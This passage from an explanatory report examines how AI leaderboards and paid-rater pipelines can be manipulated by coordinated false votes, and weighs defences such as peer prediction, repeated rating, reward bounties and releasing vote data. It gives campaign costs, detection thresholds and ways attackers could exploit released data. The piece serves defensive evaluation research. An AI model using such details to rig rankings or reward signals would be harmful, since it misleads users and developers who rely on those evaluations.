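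Under their assumptions, honesty gives a rater the highest average score and the best chance of reaching any given score, which matters if the employer rehires only people above a certain mark. The guarantee covers one person who considers lying while everyone else is honest. To stop a group from submitting the same fixed ranking, Chen and colleagues propose shuffling the answers and rewording them for each rater. That would stop raters who agreed to put the first answer on top, but not raters who agreed to favor the answer that recommends a certain brand, since the rewording has to keep the content.

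The proof also assumes that all raters see the same true ranking, each with some error. The three pharmacists from the earlier example know something that the other 37 raters don't, and they can expect to be outvoted. Paying raters for agreement would give the pharmacists a reason to keep quiet about the dangerous dose.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and a set of people's sushi preferences, and *Carrot and Stick* used the sushi data and music-listening records. Neither project paid people to rate AI answers. Evidence from people who were paid by peer prediction is discouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that Gao and colleagues ran a simple version in 2014 with online workers who played repeatedly and could see what each outcome would pay. The workers soon settled on false reports that paid more.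 The survey also reports that people with no financial reason to be honest answered more truthfully than those paid by peer prediction.

### Checking votes a second time

An employer can also give some comparisons to a second rater and look for people whose choices seldom match. With the numbers used above, two honest raters agree 68% of the time. Someone who reverses their choices on a target subject that makes up 5% of the work agrees with others 66.2% of the time overall. The employer would need about 2,700 repeated comparisons for that drop to exceed the margin of error. On the target subject alone, agreement falls to 32%, and 20 repeated comparisons on that subject would usually be enough to notice the drop.

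Repeated rating therefore works much better if the employer checks each subject separately. The second raters also have to come from outside the usual team for that subject, in case the group makes up most of it. Repeats cost money, and Miller and colleagues object that paying people to rate other people's ratings only moves the problem of honesty up one level. (They mention the news site Slashdot, which let users do this, and whose staff had noticed some moderators entering ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments.)

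On Arena, checking a random sample of votes would reveal almost nothing about a campaign. Suppose 500 of a model's 20,500 votes (2.4%) are false, and reviewers disagree with 32% of honest votes and 45% of false ones. Overall disagreement would rise from 32% to 32.3%, too small a change to detect in a check of 500 votes, which has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Reviewers would do better to check accounts that had already raised suspicion.

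Reviewers could also check the ranking by having a panel judge every model's answers to the same prompts. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) collected a suitable set of answers to study how to choose a model for each user. It took 4,916 prompts from Arena's released data and gathered an answer to each from the same ten models, requesting those that were missing. Because every model would face the same prompts, easier questions couldn't explain a gap between models.

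### Rewards for reporting false votes

Software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and a leaderboard's operator could likewise pay for evidence of organised voting. This would give someone a personal reason to expose an inflated score, a reason that rival developers mostly lack. Members of a campaign would be the best informants, since they know who organised it. An organiser who needs hundreds of real people would have to worry that any one of them might report the campaign for the reward.

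The reward is hard to set. By the earlier estimates, a campaign for a new model could cost about $455 if the site allowed 100 battles per account. With a reward of $1,000, someone could run a campaign and then report it at a profit. People might also cast clumsy false votes for a rival's model to get it investigated. The operator could limit both problems by paying only for evidence that identifies the organiser, and by removing the false votes without punishing the model's developer. No AI leaderboard seems to have tried such a reward, so nobody knows how many useful reports it would bring in.

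### Releasing the votes

Outsiders can look for suspicious patterns only in votes they can see. Arena has published two sets of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 votes, and much of the research on its weaknesses depends on data of this kind. Scale AI, by contrast, promises never to give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, and to hold back similar data for at least 60 days. It does this to stop developers from tuning their models to the ranking, but outsiders then have to trust Scale's own checks.

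Releasing voting data does help attackers, who gained more places in Min and colleagues' trial when they had all the past votes. Account histories would be the most useful part of the data for detecting a campaign, but also the most dangerous to release, because attackers could learn from them how ordinary voters behave and they may expose what people asked.

A 60-day delay would reduce the danger and still let an outside analyst correct the record, but too late to affect a model's launch or most bets on a monthly ranking. The operator could instead give a few vetted researchers immediate access under a confidentiality agreement. To test the filters as well as the ranking, they would need the times of the votes, a code for each account, and the votes that the site had discarded. The public would then depend on those researchers being independent of both the site and the developers.

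### Volunteers, employees and customers

| Design | Where it fits | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside panel | All three kinds of pool | Real panels exist, but nobody has shown that one can detect a planted campaign |
| Gold questions | Paid raters; volunteers only if the site supplies the prompts | A trial with 90 paid raters, aimed at carelessness |
| Peer prediction | Paid raters, with some trusted people among them | Theory, simulation and old preference data; real workers coordinated on false reports |
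| Repeated rating | Paid raters; volunteers who agree to share their chats | Surge's check of 500 Arena votes, which didn't look for campaigns |
| Rewards for reports | Public sites, and raters who know their colleagues | An untested idea |
| Release of votes | Public sites; vetted researchers only for product feedback | Researchers have used Arena's data to measure weaknesses |

Paying volunteers for each vote could easily backfire, because AI agents are so cheap to run that even a small cash reward would attract automated accounts. Free access to expensive models, which Showdown offers, is harder to turn into cash, and the site can withdraw it from an account that fails its checks.

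Users of a product ask private questions and rate answers only when they feel like it, so a developer can't easily slip test questions into their conversations or show those conversations to a second person. It can instead have a panel of known people compare the model before and after training on user feedback. The panel should include specialists on subjects where a small group may have supplied most of the ratings.
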